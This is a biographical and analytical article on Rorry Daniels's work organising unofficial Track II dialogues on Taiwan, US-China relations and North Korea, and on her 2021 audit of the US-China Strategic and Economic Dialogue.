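# Rorry Daniels: Career and Work on US-China and Asian Security Dialogue

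## Education, early career and the world of unofficial diplomacy

Rorry Daniels is an American specialist in Asian security. She is managing director of the Asia Society Policy Institute (ASPI) and a senior fellow at its Center for China Analysis. She is best known for her work at her previous employer, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), where she organised unofficial talks on Taiwan, US-China relations and North Korea. She also co-led a 2021 audit of the US-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the annual cabinet-level talks held under President Obama.

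### Education and languages

Daniels took her bachelor's degree at Emerson College in Boston, which specialises in communication and the arts. Her biographies differ on the subject. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Rorry Daniels* page gives screenwriting, while the National Committee on North Korea's *Rorry Daniels* page gives media studies, as does her contributor page at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, in a version last updated in January 2024. The two pages that give media studies share almost every sentence and probably go back to a single text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of two independent sources. With either degree, she came to Asian security from outside the field.

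She then earned an MS in international relations at New York University's Center for Global Affairs, where she concentrated on East and South Asia. None of the three biographies gives a year for either degree. She speaks Mandarin, according to the Chicago Council's page, and the other two biographies describe her as proficient. None of them mentions where or when she learned it.

### Fellowships and memberships

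The earliest dated entry on her list is a Korea Society Kim Koo Foundation fellowship, in the 2015 cohort. The Korea Society is an American non-profit that promotes understanding between the United States and Korea. According to its *2015 Van Fleet Award Honoree*, the businessman Ho Youn Kim established the foundation and named it after Kim Koo (1876–1949), premier of the Korean Provisional Government, the independence movement's government in exile during Japanese rule of Korea. Daniels's biographies don't describe what the fellows in her cohort did. The fellowship seems to be a common step for people in her line of work. Two current NCAFP staff members, Emily Sparkman and Amanda Ghanooni, are also Kim Koo fellows.

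She was also a Young Leader of the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu. The Pacific Forum's *Young Leaders Program* page describes a scheme, started in 2004, for people aged roughly 25 to 35 who have some years of experience in the region's security and have finished or are finishing a graduate degree. Members can apply to attend the institute's 15 to 20 conferences and events each year. Staff choose who goes to each one, and those chosen often have to prepare in advance and write a paper afterwards, which the institute may publish. The programme is a wide network, with more than 1,000 current members from 56 countries, so membership is not a rare honour, but it gives junior specialists the chance to attend meetings with senior ones.

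No biography gives the date she joined the programme. The National Committee on North Korea's page uses the older name "Pacific Forum CSIS", from the institute's years of affiliation with the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, so she probably joined while that name was current. The institute still used it in late 2017.

In 2022 Daniels became a Mansfield-Luce scholar. Two American foundations, the Maureen and Mike Mansfield Foundation and the Henry Luce Foundation, launched the Mansfield-Luce Asia Scholars Network in 2019 because Americans who study Northeast Asia seldom work with those who study Southeast Asia, so few people understand the region as a whole. The Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *Ann-Marie Murphy Named a Mansfield-Luce Asia Scholar* (2022) describes this aim and adds that the network is meant for people who can take part in policymaking over the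 medium and long term. Members go on a retreat and a trip to Asia and meet leaders from universities, business and government, according to Seton Hall University's *Diplomacy Professor Selected as Mansfield-Luce Asia Scholar and Spearheads Southeast Asia Project* (2022). Both notices are about another scholar in the second cohort, which formed in January and February 2022, consistent with the year Daniels became a scholar.

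She is also a member of the National Committee on North Korea, an American organisation for people with professional knowledge of that country, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit founded in 1966 that runs exchanges and public education about China. Despite the similar names, neither has any formal tie to her former employer, the NCAFP. Her biographies don't give a starting date for either membership.

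### The NCAFP and her posts there

Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* made him a leading theorist of political realism, co-founded the NCAFP in 1974. Realism treats international politics as a contest of interests and power, and the organisation still describes its outlook as non-partisan and realist. It aims to help resolve conflicts that threaten American interests. It holds closed meetings for this purpose, and also publishes reports and runs public events.

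The model came out of the NCAFP's work on Northern Ireland. William Flynn, an insurance executive, became its chairman in 1993. At the end of that year the British and Irish governments issued the Downing Street Declaration, a joint statement of principles for a settlement, and the NCAFP took out a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* challenging every party to the conflict to come to a conference in New York and argue its case. The NCAFP says it was instrumental in persuading President Clinton to grant a visa to Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, and that Adams's contacts in New York and Washington then gave his party the confidence to enter negotiations. Many other people contributed to the peace process, but this experience explains why the NCAFP believed that a private body could help in a conflict between governments, and why it soon applied the same method to Asia.

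Its cross-Strait project, on relations between mainland China and Taiwan, dates from the crisis of the mid-1990s, when China fired missiles into the waters around the island. That project and a parallel one on US-China relations grew into the Forum on Asia-Pacific Security, where Daniels worked. The Forum later added talks on North Korea's nuclear programme and on the American alliances with Japan and South Korea. Donald Zagoria, a political scientist who had taught at Hunter College and advised the Carter administration, was its project director for part of her time there. According to the Wilson Center's *Donald Zagoria* page, the Forum ran five major dialogues on regional security under him.

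The order of Daniels's posts at the NCAFP is clearer than their dates, and none of her biographies gives the year she joined. The earliest record of her there whose date can be estimated is the NCAFP's *The Forum on Asia-Pacific Security's Annual Trip to Asia*, an undated notice of a three-week visit to Taiwan, China, South Korea and Japan. It lists her as both associate project director of the Forum and deputy director of the NCAFP as a whole. The delegation met Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, and South Korea's unification minister, Hong Yong-pyo. Hong took office in March 2015 and Ma left office in May 2016, so the trip took place between those months. Autumn 2015 is most likely, because the visits were annual and the others on record took place late in the year. Zagoria reported on one from October 13 to 27, and the NCAFP dates another to December 2017.

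Daniels was also on the December 2017 trip, although the notice gives her no title. Her speaker's page at the Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, is titled *Rorry Daniels*. It lists her as associate project director and links to one past event, a public briefing. The Wilson Center's announcement for the briefing, *Security Challenges in East Asia*, describes a discussion of cross-Strait relations after the Chinese Communist Party's 19th Congress, which met in October 2017. The discussion was to draw on recent meetings in Taipei, Beijing and Seoul, the three stops of the December trip. If the Wilson Center took her title from that briefing, she was still associate project director in the winter of 2017–18, more than two years after the title first appears.

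She later became the Forum's deputy project director. Her biographies do not give the date of the promotion or either of her Forum titles. According to them, she managed the NCAFP's research and its unofficial dialogues on Asian security, especially on cross-Strait relations, US-China relations and the North Korean nuclear programme. Her position as deputy project director was in one programme and was separate from the organisation-wide post of "deputy director of the NCAFP" in the earlier notice. She held that post while she was still the Forum's associate project director.

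The equivalent post today gives some idea of the daily work. Sparkman, now the Forum's deputy director, manages its dialogues, public events, fundraising events and programmes for younger specialists. The dialogues depend on this fundraising and organizing. The delegation lists also suggest that Daniels had an organizing role. In 2017 she travelled with a former chairman of the American Institute in Taiwan (which handles American relations with the island in place of an embassy), a retired rear admiral, a former senior State Department official and Ralph Cossa of the Pacific Forum. She was the only one of the five listed under the NCAFP.

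### Track II dialogue and official dialogue

The talks she organised are usually called Track II dialogues. In them, scholars, former officials and other experts from different countries discuss policy without negotiating for their governments. The NCAFP's *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy* uses a definition from William Perry, a former US secretary of defense, who described Track II as a dialogue between non-officials meant to fill the gap in the official one.

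Official dialogue, or Track I, is the ordinary business of governments. *Track One*, an entry in a glossary of Asia-Pacific security terms, identifies its most important feature, which is that people attend as representatives of their governments and listeners assume that what they say is national policy, however relaxed the setting. A retired diplomat can therefore think aloud about a compromise, while a serving diplomat who does so has in effect offered it.

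Track 1.5 lies between the two. Serving officials sit beside the experts and nominally speak for themselves. *The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), treats the officials' presence as a signal in itself. Diplomats have little time, so a ministry that sends one on a flight of twelve or fourteen hours has decided that the process is worth something. The Forum has also used this format. In June 2016, according to the NCAFP, it held a Track 1.5 meeting in New York with a group that included officials from Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office.

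The labels are used more loosely than their definitions suggest. The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia-Pacific, a network of national committees set up in 1992–93, is called Track II although it admits officials "in their private capacities", according to Victoria University of Wellington's *The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia-Pacific*. In practice, the tracks differ more in whether a speaker's words bind a government than in who pays the speaker's salary.

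Governments mostly tolerate private citizens discussing war and peace with their rivals, mainly because they risk so little by it. A government can adopt or ignore an idea from a Track II meeting without ever having to admit that the idea was discussed. The NCAFP argues for the method partly on the grounds that experts can raise options nobody would bring up in a formal negotiation, and that repeated meetings give new ideas time to gain acceptance.

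Unofficial talks can also take place where no official channel exists. Washington has no formal diplomatic relations with Taipei, and Beijing does not recognise the government there, so the three cannot hold an ordinary official meeting about the Taiwan Strait, but scholars from all three places can meet. The NCAFP calls its cross-Strait project the only authoritative channel on security policy among scholars from the three sides. That is a large claim for the organisation to make about its own work, but its access is easier to verify. On the trip that probably took place in 2015, Daniels and her colleagues met both Taiwan's president and Zhang Zhijun, Beijing's minister in charge of Taiwan affairs, which no serving American secretary of state could have done.

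An unofficial forum can also let governments try a format at low risk before they adopt it officially. The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, a Track 1.5 forum founded in 1993, brought together China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas. The same six later met officially in the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. The IGCC's *Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue* describes the forum as the precedent for those talks, but the IGCC is writing about its own project, and the forum did not necessarily lead to the talks just because it came first.

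Independent evidence that Track II dialogue changes policy is modest. In *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific*, Simon (2001) studied the Council for Security Cooperation and found "some support" for the view that such expert networks help with innovation, early warning and consensus building. The Council prepared studies and recommendations for an official body, the security forum of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The NCAFP's Forum has no such standing recipient. Its ideas spread through published reports, briefings and participants' personal contacts, which makes them much harder to trace. In *Diplomacy in Action*, the NCAFP sums up its impact by counting more than 500 Track II dialogues over more than thirty years, but this count does not show how often a government did anything differently as a result.

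### The Chatham House Rule

The Forum holds its dialogues under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what was said but not who said it or which organisation the speaker belongs to. The rule is less strict than keeping a meeting off the record, which usually means that nothing said there may be reported. The NCAFP uses both terms for its meetings, but it regularly publishes summaries of them, so the Chatham House Rule describes its practice better.

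The rule is meant to help people speak candidly. The *Eleventh Korea-US Strategic Forum Report* (2013), from a similar series of meetings between American and South Korean experts, describes "individual confidentiality" that lets participants talk openly and in depth, while the organisers still publish the discussion in the hope of informing policy. A former general, for example, can question his own country's strategy without being publicly named.

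Protecting that candour leaves readers with less information. The NCAFP's *Forum on Asia Pacific-Security's Track II Dialogues* (2026), a recap of three conferences in May 2026, names the moderator, the countries and the subjects, which ranged from leaders' summits to rules for artificial intelligence, but attributes nothing to anyone. An outsider cannot tell whether a concern came from a retired ambassador who still has influence with a minister or from a scholar who has none, or whether one person raised it or ten. The same limit applies to the reports Daniels wrote on the Forum's meetings. The participants' opinions they relay belong to unnamed people and cannot be credited to her.

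## Running dialogues on Taiwan, China and North Korea

### How a dialogue works

The NCAFP's Forum on Asia-Pacific Security held an online meeting about the Taiwan Strait in November 2021. *Whither the Status Quo?* (Thornton, 2021) lists the twenty participants. Five were mainland Chinese scholars, from Xiamen, Fudan and Peking universities and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Most of the others were American specialists on the region or academics and think-tank researchers from Taiwan. The Forum tends to invite the same people back, so they can notice when a counterpart's position has changed since the last meeting. *The Fragile Stability of Cross-Taiwan Strait Relations* (Thornton and Sparkman, 2026) lists ten of the twenty at the latest session, including three of the five mainland scholars.

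Some participants are closer to government than the label "Track II" implies. In May 2019 the Forum and the Korea Society held a one-day conference in New York with Americans, Chinese and South Koreans. Corrado's (2019) list of participants in *U.S.-ROK-China Trilateral Report* includes South Korea's consul general in New York and the acting U.S. deputy assistant secretary of state for Japan and Korea, although he describes the group as scholars and former officials acting in their personal capacities. The South Korean foreign ministry also helped pay for the event.

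Participants usually begin with what has changed since they last met. Each side then explains its own government's conduct and questions the others about theirs. In November 2021, for instance, Chinese participants asked whether President Biden's remarks meant that Washington was giving up "strategic ambiguity", its practice of not saying whether it would defend Taiwan. According to Thornton, the Americans replied that, as they understood it, there was no intention to change the policy. Such answers come from people who are likely to know, but they are not binding. The last part of a meeting covers practical steps the governments might take.

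Afterwards, one or two people, usually from the Forum's staff, write a report of five to twelve pages. It normally opens with recommendations and then summarises the discussion, attributing remarks to "a Taiwan participant" or "an American participant". The participants don't vote on the text. Thornton and Sparkman say in a footnote that their report reflects their own notes and observations and "is not a consensus document".

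The reports are public and are not addressed to any one reader. Their recommendations are mostly for the governments concerned, and Zagoria offered those from one of the Forum's annual trips to Asia "for official consideration". The trips were still running in December 2025, when Thornton, Sparkman and Williams visited five cities. Their report, *Stability at an Inflection Point* (2026), makes recommendations for American foreign policy.

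Daniels worked under two heads of the Forum, first Donald Zagoria and then Susan Thornton, a retired diplomat who had been acting assistant secretary of state for East Asia. Thornton had taken over as project director by January 2021, and Zagoria was still the NCAFP's senior vice president late that year. Juliet Lee was the Forum's project manager from at least May 2019 to November 2021. Daniels, as deputy project director, was a participant at the 2019 conference on Korea and an observer at the 2021 meeting on Taiwan.

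### *Avoiding a Taiwan Crisis*

In *Avoiding a Taiwan Crisis*, Daniels (2020) described two meetings on the Taiwan Strait, held in October and December 2020, before and after the American presidential election. The same people from Taiwan, mainland China and the United States attended both.

Before the October meeting, Chinese fighter jets had crossed the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait, and Taiwan had sent up aircraft to intercept them. Taiwan's legislature had just passed a resolution, with support from both main parties, urging the government to seek official relations with Washington. The participants' immediate worry was an accident that might lead to war.

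Each side had its own account of how things had got so bad. In Taiwan's account, President Tsai Ing-wen had kept her first inaugural promise to preserve the status quo, and Beijing had given her nothing in return. The crackdown in Hong Kong and Taiwan's exclusion from the World Health Assembly, the World Health Organization's governing body, had made matters worse. One Taiwanese participant said that Beijing's heavy-handedness had unified the island. The same participant rejected a mainland colleague's description of the situation as "dangerous", preferring "dynamic and unstable".

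The mainland participants said Tsai herself had broken the status quo by refusing any formula that placed Taiwan within one China. They also said she was using Hong Kong and the pandemic to hold on to power, and that Washington was encouraging her by raising the level of its contacts and selling arms. They were more urgently afraid that President Trump might provoke a conflict in East Asia to help his re-election. They pointed to the halt in communication between the two governments, speeches by senior American officials attacking the Communist Party's legitimacy, and more American military activity in the South China Sea.

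The Americans argued strongly that a war would not help Trump win. They also denied that Washington had upgraded its relations with Taiwan, saying that none of its actions broke with precedent. By December nobody was raising the idea of a deliberate provocation. The Americans' arguments may have contributed to this change, but the election was over by then, and the American and Chinese militaries had discussed crisis communication in late October. The change is therefore weak evidence that the dialogue calmed anyone.

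The governments in Beijing and Taipei could not have this argument officially because of a dispute over the 1992 Consensus. The name refers to contacts in 1992, including a meeting in Hong Kong, between semi-official bodies from the two sides. The Kuomintang (KMT), which then governed Taiwan, says the two sides agreed that there is one China, with each free to interpret what that means. Taipei could take it to mean the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, and Beijing could take it to mean the People's Republic. Beijing stresses the "one China" part and says much less about differing interpretations. Tsai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) disputes that the two sides reached a consensus at all. While the KMT's Ma Ying-jeou was president, from 2008 to 2016, the phrase was vague enough for both governments to accept it and talk. When Tsai took office in 2016 and declined to endorse it,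 Beijing cut off official contact.

Daniels describes the resulting deadlock, in which Beijing demands that Taipei accept the 1992 Consensus or some other one-China formula before any talks, while Taipei will talk only without preconditions. Talks could begin only if one side gave up its position, and neither trusts the other enough to go first. In the 2021 meeting, Chinese participants objected to Tsai's description of the two sides of the Strait as not subordinate to each other, which they took for a "two state" theory. Taiwanese participants cited a precedent, saying that the politician James Soong had used similar words in 2000. According to Thornton, the Chinese side rejected the comparison because Soong had spoken within a one-China understanding.

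Because official talks were not possible, Daniels called for an "authoritative cross-Strait signaling mechanism" that would not depend on military activity. When two governments don't talk, each has to guess what the other means by a flight or a naval exercise. Leaders can signal some of their intentions in speeches, but Daniels considered speeches too infrequent and not detailed enough. She did not specify who would operate the mechanism or how governments would know that a signal was authentic.

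The most concrete idea from the December meeting was an exchange of lists. Each side would tell the other what it could do to show goodwill and stop relations from getting worse, and what it expected in return. According to Daniels, the exchange could build confidence, move the relationship from military and political action back to dialogue, and signal that neither side was in a hurry to settle Taiwan's status. It would not require agreement on the 1992 Consensus. But one side would still have to act on its list first, so the problem of who moves first would return later.

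The participants exchanged some small reassurances of this kind in December. One from Taiwan said the defence ministry had played down the prospect of more American arms sales in 2021. One from the mainland said the Taiwan paragraph of China's new five-year plan emphasised peaceful development rather than reunification. They also discussed unofficial exchanges, which had become risky. The mainland had arrested Taiwanese professors, some of whom favoured closer ties, and Taiwan's anti-subversion law made its own scholars nervous about contact. Participants suggested that Beijing release the detainees and that Taipei clarify what the law prohibits.

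It is not always clear which ideas are Daniels's own. She usually attributes judgements to one side or to an unnamed participant in her account of the meetings, but often does not in the list of takeaways at the front. There she writes that a "total cut-off" of communication had caused serious miscalculation in the second half of 2020, and that the absence of a crisis did not make the danger less serious. The Taipei Times reported the first point as something the participants had agreed on, which goes further than Daniels's text. The claim of a "total cut-off" is also a little too strong, given the military talks she records in October. The call for a signalling mechanism is best read as her conclusion from the discussion. She introduces the lists as an open question and doesn't say who thought of them.

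### Other writing, and the work on North Korea

Six months earlier, in June 2020, Daniels introduced ChinaFile's *Has COVID-19 Changed How China's Leaders Approach National Security?*, a written discussion among specialists. She wrote that Chinese leaders had long held that development at home depended on a calm environment abroad, and that some analysts argued Beijing therefore tries to improve relations with its neighbours when it is in trouble. Yet in 2020, she noted, with its economy damaged and its handling of the outbreak criticised abroad, Beijing stepped up its activity around Taiwan and in the South and East China Seas, and restricted imports of Australian beef and barley after Canberra pressed for more openness about the virus.

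Daniels concluded that these actions "defy" the analysts' argument. She asked whether China had changed its mind about the value of a calm environment or about its ability to create one. One contributor replied that leaders under pressure at home could not risk looking weak abroad. Another called that link misleading, citing a survey of 23 countries and regions in which Chinese respondents were the most satisfied with their government's response to the virus.

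Her work on North Korea's nuclear programme is harder to assess because no publication on it under her own name has been found, though one may exist. The public record does show that she took part in two group projects.

The first was the May 2019 conference, three months after a summit in Hanoi between Trump and Kim Jong Un had ended without a deal. Corrado explains that Trump wanted complete denuclearisation in return for lifting all sanctions, while Kim offered only to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for relief from five UN Security Council resolutions. The participants also disagreed about whether the North would tolerate American troops in South Korea after a peace settlement. A Chinese participant thought it would, because Pyongyang had removed a demand for their withdrawal from its constitution in 1992. An American responded by citing 54 statements in North Korean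 state media that called for the troops to leave. No North Korean was present to clarify Pyongyang's position. Someone suggested drawing up a matrix of the minimum that Washington and Pyongyang would each need, similar to the lists exchanged in the later Taiwan meetings.

Daniels also coordinated a group of ten younger specialists from the United States, Japan and South Korea, who met online in late 2020. Their recommendations appear in the NCAFP's *Reinvesting in U.S.-Japan-Republic of Korea Strategic Relations* (2021). They proposed using COVID-19 vaccine distribution to restart talks with Pyongyang. They also suggested a joint committee to search North Korean records for Japanese and South Korean citizens the North had abducted. In exchange, Japan would support a phased nuclear deal. Daniels is not listed as a member of the group that made these proposals.

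### The limits of unofficial talks

People at a Track II meeting cannot commit their governments, and a government can prevent the meeting altogether. In early 2017 the NCAFP, led by Zagoria, arranged for six North Koreans to come to New York under Choe Son-hui, the head of American affairs at their foreign ministry. According to a news report from the time, *Trump Administration Cancels Back-Channel Talks With North Korea*, the State Department told the organisers one Friday morning that it would grant the visas, then reversed the decision that afternoon. Malaysia had just announced that the killers of Kim Jong Un's half-brother had used VX nerve agent. The Week's *Planned U.S.-North Korea talks canceled* gave the reason as unknown and mentioned a recent missile test as another possibility. It is also unknown whether Daniels was involved in the plan.

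The planned meeting caused confusion even though it never took place. The State Department said the government had had no plans to engage in Track II talks. But *Misunderstanding the meetings*, a commentary in the Korea JoongAng Daily, complained that the American coverage had led many South Koreans to expect Washington to change its policy without consulting them.

The young specialists whom Daniels coordinated called unofficial dialogue a "more flexible complement" to official talks, and the organisers do not claim that it can replace them. Thornton reports that participants in the 2021 Taiwan meeting found Track II useful for clarifying intentions but still asked for more authoritative channels.

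Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking a summary against what people said. This problem was worst in 2020, when the NCAFP did not even publish participants' names. The 2021 and 2026 reports list participants, so readers can at least see who attended. Organisers want anonymity to encourage candour, but it may also give participants some protection, as the arrests of Taiwanese professors suggest.

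Influence on policy is the hardest effect to show, and the record on the Taiwan Strait isn't encouraging. In 2020 Daniels called for a way to signal without military activity. A year later Thornton found that all three sides were misreading one another's signals, and in August 2026 Thornton and Sparkman still described the parties as "over-reliant on military signaling". They add that the dialogue has called for more cross-Strait contact every year, yet there are now fewer channels for discussing the relationship than at any time in recent history. They argue that sustained dialogue is one of the few practical tools left for reducing mistrust and the risk of accidental escalation. That could be true even if governments ignore every recommendation, but it is very difficult to test because a crisis that the talks helped to prevent would leave no trace.

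The dialogue continues under Thornton, without Daniels. At the 2026 session, participants thought tensions had eased somewhat, mainly because of President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. China was flying fewer sorties around Taiwan, although its coast guard had become more active. The participants again argued about the 1992 Consensus, including whether anyone had changed its original terms, without reaching agreement. They also tried something like the exchange Daniels had described in 2020. Mainland participants suggested that the DPP make a symbolic gesture concerning its party charter or its 2007 "Normal Country Resolution", which asserts Taiwan's separate statehood. The Taiwanese participants said this would be difficult in a democracy and would at least require a step from Beijing in return, which the mainland participants said would also be difficult.

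## The audit of the US-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue

Official talks are easier to evaluate than unofficial ones because governments usually publish what they have agreed. For the 2021 audit, Daniels and her colleagues collected seven years of published agreements from the US-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED) and tried to find out what resulted from them.

### How the S&ED worked

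The S&ED's yearly cabinet-level talks ran from 2009 to 2016 and combined two dialogues from George W. Bush's presidency. One was the Treasury's Strategic Economic Dialogue, which Bush and President Hu Jintao launched in 2006 to manage immediate tensions and the longer-term relationship, according to the Paulson Institute's *A Strategic Economic Engagement*. The other was the Senior Dialogue, in which deputy or under secretaries of state discussed security and foreign policy with their Chinese counterparts. Obama and Hu agreed to create the S&ED when they first met, in London in April 2009, as Wilder wrote in *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2009).

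The merger raised security questions to the level of the secretary of state. It also annoyed the Treasury, where some officials thought the State Department wanted to take over their responsibilities. Thornton, who was then working on China at the State Department, explains the merger differently in The China Project's *What the U.S. got out of China engagement through the S&ED*, the transcript of a podcast she recorded with Daniels soon after the audit came out. She says the economic talks produced results and had Beijing's attention, while the security talks mostly produced frustration. American officials hoped that China would take security more seriously if it had equal standing with economics.

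Each round lasted two days. Thornton estimates that more than a hundred Chinese officials, and perhaps two hundred, flew over when the United States hosted. One year the State Department used the atrium of the Reagan Building in Washington and curtained off parts of it for side meetings. The agenda grew as more cabinet secretaries asked to see their counterparts, and it eventually included advice on setting up national parks. With so many people present, some of the most senior had only a few minutes to speak. Much of the negotiating therefore took place in smaller meetings during the rest of the year. A separate trade commission, set up in 1983, met each winter and discussed some of the same issues, so officials could make a promise in the summer and check on it a few months later.

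The Trump administration suspended the S&ED, according to the South China Morning Post's *How have US-China talks failed and succeeded in recent years?*. By 2021, many in Washington saw the dialogue as a waste of time, or as part of an engagement policy that had helped a rival grow.

### The team and its method

The NCAFP and the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker peace organisation, published the audit on September 13, 2021. The NCAFP's *Engagement Revisited* (2021), which announced it, also credits four independent researchers. Daniels led the audit with Daniel Jasper, who handled public education and advocacy on Asia for the AFSC. Together with the four researchers, they would make up the team of six that she describes. Tiffany Barron, a doctoral candidate in politics at Princeton, spoke with Daniels and Jasper at the launch and was probably one of the four.

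Thornton, who oversaw the audit as head of the Forum, had helped to run the S&ED as a diplomat. Both sponsors were already committed to dialogue. These are good reasons to look closely at how the team reached its findings, though they do not make the findings wrong.

The team started from the lists of outcomes that the two governments issued after each round. The U.S. Department of State's *Joint Statement on the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2012), for example, sets out the results of the security talks that Hillary Clinton and State Councillor Dai Bingguo chaired in Beijing that May. Daniels and her colleagues assembled over 900 outcomes from 2010 to 2016, leaving out the first round in 2009. The announcement refers to "nearly 1,000 commitments", but one outcome might contain several commitments or none.

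Each researcher took about 150 outcomes and checked whether each one contained a commitment and whether it could be measured. Some were too vague to measure as written, and Daniels gives the example of a pledge to strengthen cooperation in Africa's Great Lakes region. In such cases the team tried to devise a measure. The researchers then searched public sources for evidence that the government concerned had kept its promise, such as a new Chinese regulation, a signed agreement or emissions data.

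They put the results into two public spreadsheets, one for the State Department's outcomes and one for the Treasury's. According to the NCAFP's *Strategic & Economic Dialogue Databases* page, each entry gives the official text, the commitments in it, judgements on whether they were measurable and whether the team could verify them, and an assessment of progress with its sources. Readers can submit corrections with credible evidence. This is the strongest feature of the design, since a reader who doubts the overall conclusion can look up a single commitment and dispute its assessment.

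The team also interviewed people who had worked on the S&ED, to fill gaps in the public record and ask about benefits that a list of outcomes would not show. Most were working-level officials from the State Department, the Treasury, the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and other agencies. The number of interviewees is uncertain. Thornton refers to "dozens of interviews" in the announcement, while Lew mentions ten American diplomats in a newspaper report on the audit, *Top-level China-US talks led to big gains in Obama years*. Both could be right if Lew's figure leaves out officials from other departments, but neither of them says so. Daniels mentions no Chinese interviewees, which is a serious gap in a study of why China changed its behaviour.

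One of Daniels's favourite results is a real-time email link for warning of satellite collisions. When the S&ED began, American officials worried that an American and a Chinese satellite might collide, and that the debris would damage commercial satellites or fall to Earth. If they saw a collision coming, they could warn the Chinese only by fax, and Daniels recalls that faxes to China often got no reply. Over the following years, officials who had come to know each other through the S&ED set up the email link. This result suits the audit's method well because a researcher can check whether a link exists, even if the original promise was only to communicate better. The link's benefit is harder to measure. Daniels cites no collision that it prevented, and concedes that the benefit isn't visible from day to day.

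### Findings in five areas

The audit's most quoted finding is that China generally kept its commitments. In the American Friends Service Committee's *Researchers find engagement with China yielded significant benefits to the United States* (2021), Jasper says China kept the "vast majority" of them. The announcement gives no percentage and doesn't explain whether he means a majority of all the commitments or only of those the team could verify. The difference may be large, since Daniels says the team found no data for many of them. She makes the narrower claim in the podcast that the data do not show a pattern of broken promises that would discredit the whole dialogue.

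On **macroeconomic stability**, each government promised changes to its own economy after the 2008 financial crisis. China promised to raise domestic consumption, and Jasper reports an increase of about six percentage points, but he doesn't give the years or say what the percentage is a share of. The United States promised to save more and strengthen its public finances, partly through healthcare reform. Hardly anyone would credit the dialogue for American healthcare reform, so the United States clearly kept that promise for its own reasons. Jasper's narrower examples are better. The two sides made specific commitments on over-the-counter derivatives, financial contracts that firms trade privately and that had played a large part in the crisis, and he says they kept them. China also gave foreign financial firms more access to its market.

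The podcast's evidence on **intellectual property** is thinner and includes no figures. Thornton points to China's new intellectual-property courts and says that most American companies operating there would describe great progress. She admits that China moved too slowly for its critics and that new loopholes tended to open as old ones closed. The podcast's host, Kaiser Kuo, suggests that the progress also came about because Chinese companies were starting to own valuable intellectual property and wanted protection from one another.

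The United States and China had worked together on infectious disease since the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expanded its Beijing office during the S&ED years. Daniels believes the office had up to ten American staff at one point, and perhaps fifty local employees. When Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014, the Americans contributed technical expertise, while the Chinese provided resources and set up containment centres. In 2016 the two countries agreed to help establish an African CDC. The Trump administration withdrew from that project over concerns about what China would do with Africans' health data, and China went ahead without the United States. American law had already made cooperation awkward. Jasper had heard of joint training sessions in Africa at which the Americans had to ask Chinese officials to leave the room, because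 the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 restricted aid work with communist countries.

On **climate**, Thornton calls the S&ED "absolutely essential" to the progress from the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009 to the Paris Agreement. She argues that years of joint projects, on subjects such as carbon capture and environmental standards, showed Chinese officials how they could cut emissions and so made them willing to promise cuts. This is plausible, but it is a participant's judgement. Daniels gives more measurable evidence from a joint Clean Energy Research Center, which produced 44 significant research results and a number of patent applications between 2011 and 2015. The two governments paid half its cost, and companies, universities and laboratories paid the rest. A US government accountability report later praised the center's rules for protecting participants' intellectual property. Companies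 were still reluctant to share their most sensitive technology, but Daniels says that good research went ahead.

On **security**, the two countries jointly trained Afghan diplomats and later Afghan health workers. China agreed to American requests to mediate in South Sudan and to contribute more to UN peacekeeping. The two countries also worked together to convert nuclear plants from highly enriched uranium to low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for weapons, first in China and then in other countries, mostly in Africa. Thornton adds an agreement from late in the Obama years that governments should not hack companies to steal commercial secrets. The two sides reached it outside the S&ED, but she says it depended on relationships that law-enforcement officials had developed there. She reports that Chinese commercial hacking fell significantly after the agreement, but acknowledges that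 China has since failed to observe it.

### Four criticisms of the S&ED

Daniels groups the complaints about the S&ED under four headings, and the audit answers some of them much better than others.

Many critics called the S&ED a talking shop because Chinese negotiators had no authority to decide anything in the room. Jasper accepts that two days of protocol left little time for bargaining, but he thinks the critics misunderstand how the meetings worked. American officials could raise a blocked issue with senior Chinese leaders, who would agree to a broad statement of principle. Those leaders could then use the statement to instruct their subordinates, and the next working-level meeting would go better. Thornton gives the example of an American under secretary who wanted to discuss a marine conservation area in the Antarctic. For some time nobody in Beijing would talk about it. The Chinese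 coast guard turned out to have a say in the decision, and the Americans were able to meet the right official only because the S&ED included the coast guard.

Daniels adds that talking had value even where the two sides did not agree. In negotiations to increase air traffic between the countries, the Americans discovered they had been wrong about what was holding the Chinese back. Officials also got to know their counterparts, so they knew whom to call in a crisis. The evidence for these benefits comes from interviews with people who had spent years of their careers on the process, not from the spreadsheets.

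The audit's team has a much weaker answer to the complaint that the S&ED was too broad to be strategic, because they largely agree with it. One interviewee told them that if the United States prioritises everything, it prioritises nothing. Outsiders had made a similar point while the talks were still running. On The Diplomat's *Strategic Security Dialogue* page, the summary of an article by Jean-Marc Blanchard and Maya Horin urges both countries to rethink the format "before it loses all value". Thornton counters that the agenda grew because new problems came up that required the two governments to coordinate.

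Other sceptics say that the S&ED was unnecessary because China only promised what it was going to do anyway. Jasper replies that even if this is true, the United States gained a chance to influence how China did it. The audit found, for instance, that China became more open about regulatory changes and shared drafts of its laws. He also argues that the years after 2017 provide a counterfactual, since the talks stopped and China moved away from American interests. This second argument is weak because a trade war, a pandemic and a general hardening of policy in both capitals came in the same years, and any of them could explain the change. The audit's data can directly test only a related charge, that China broke its promises, and this looks exaggerated for the commitments the team could check.

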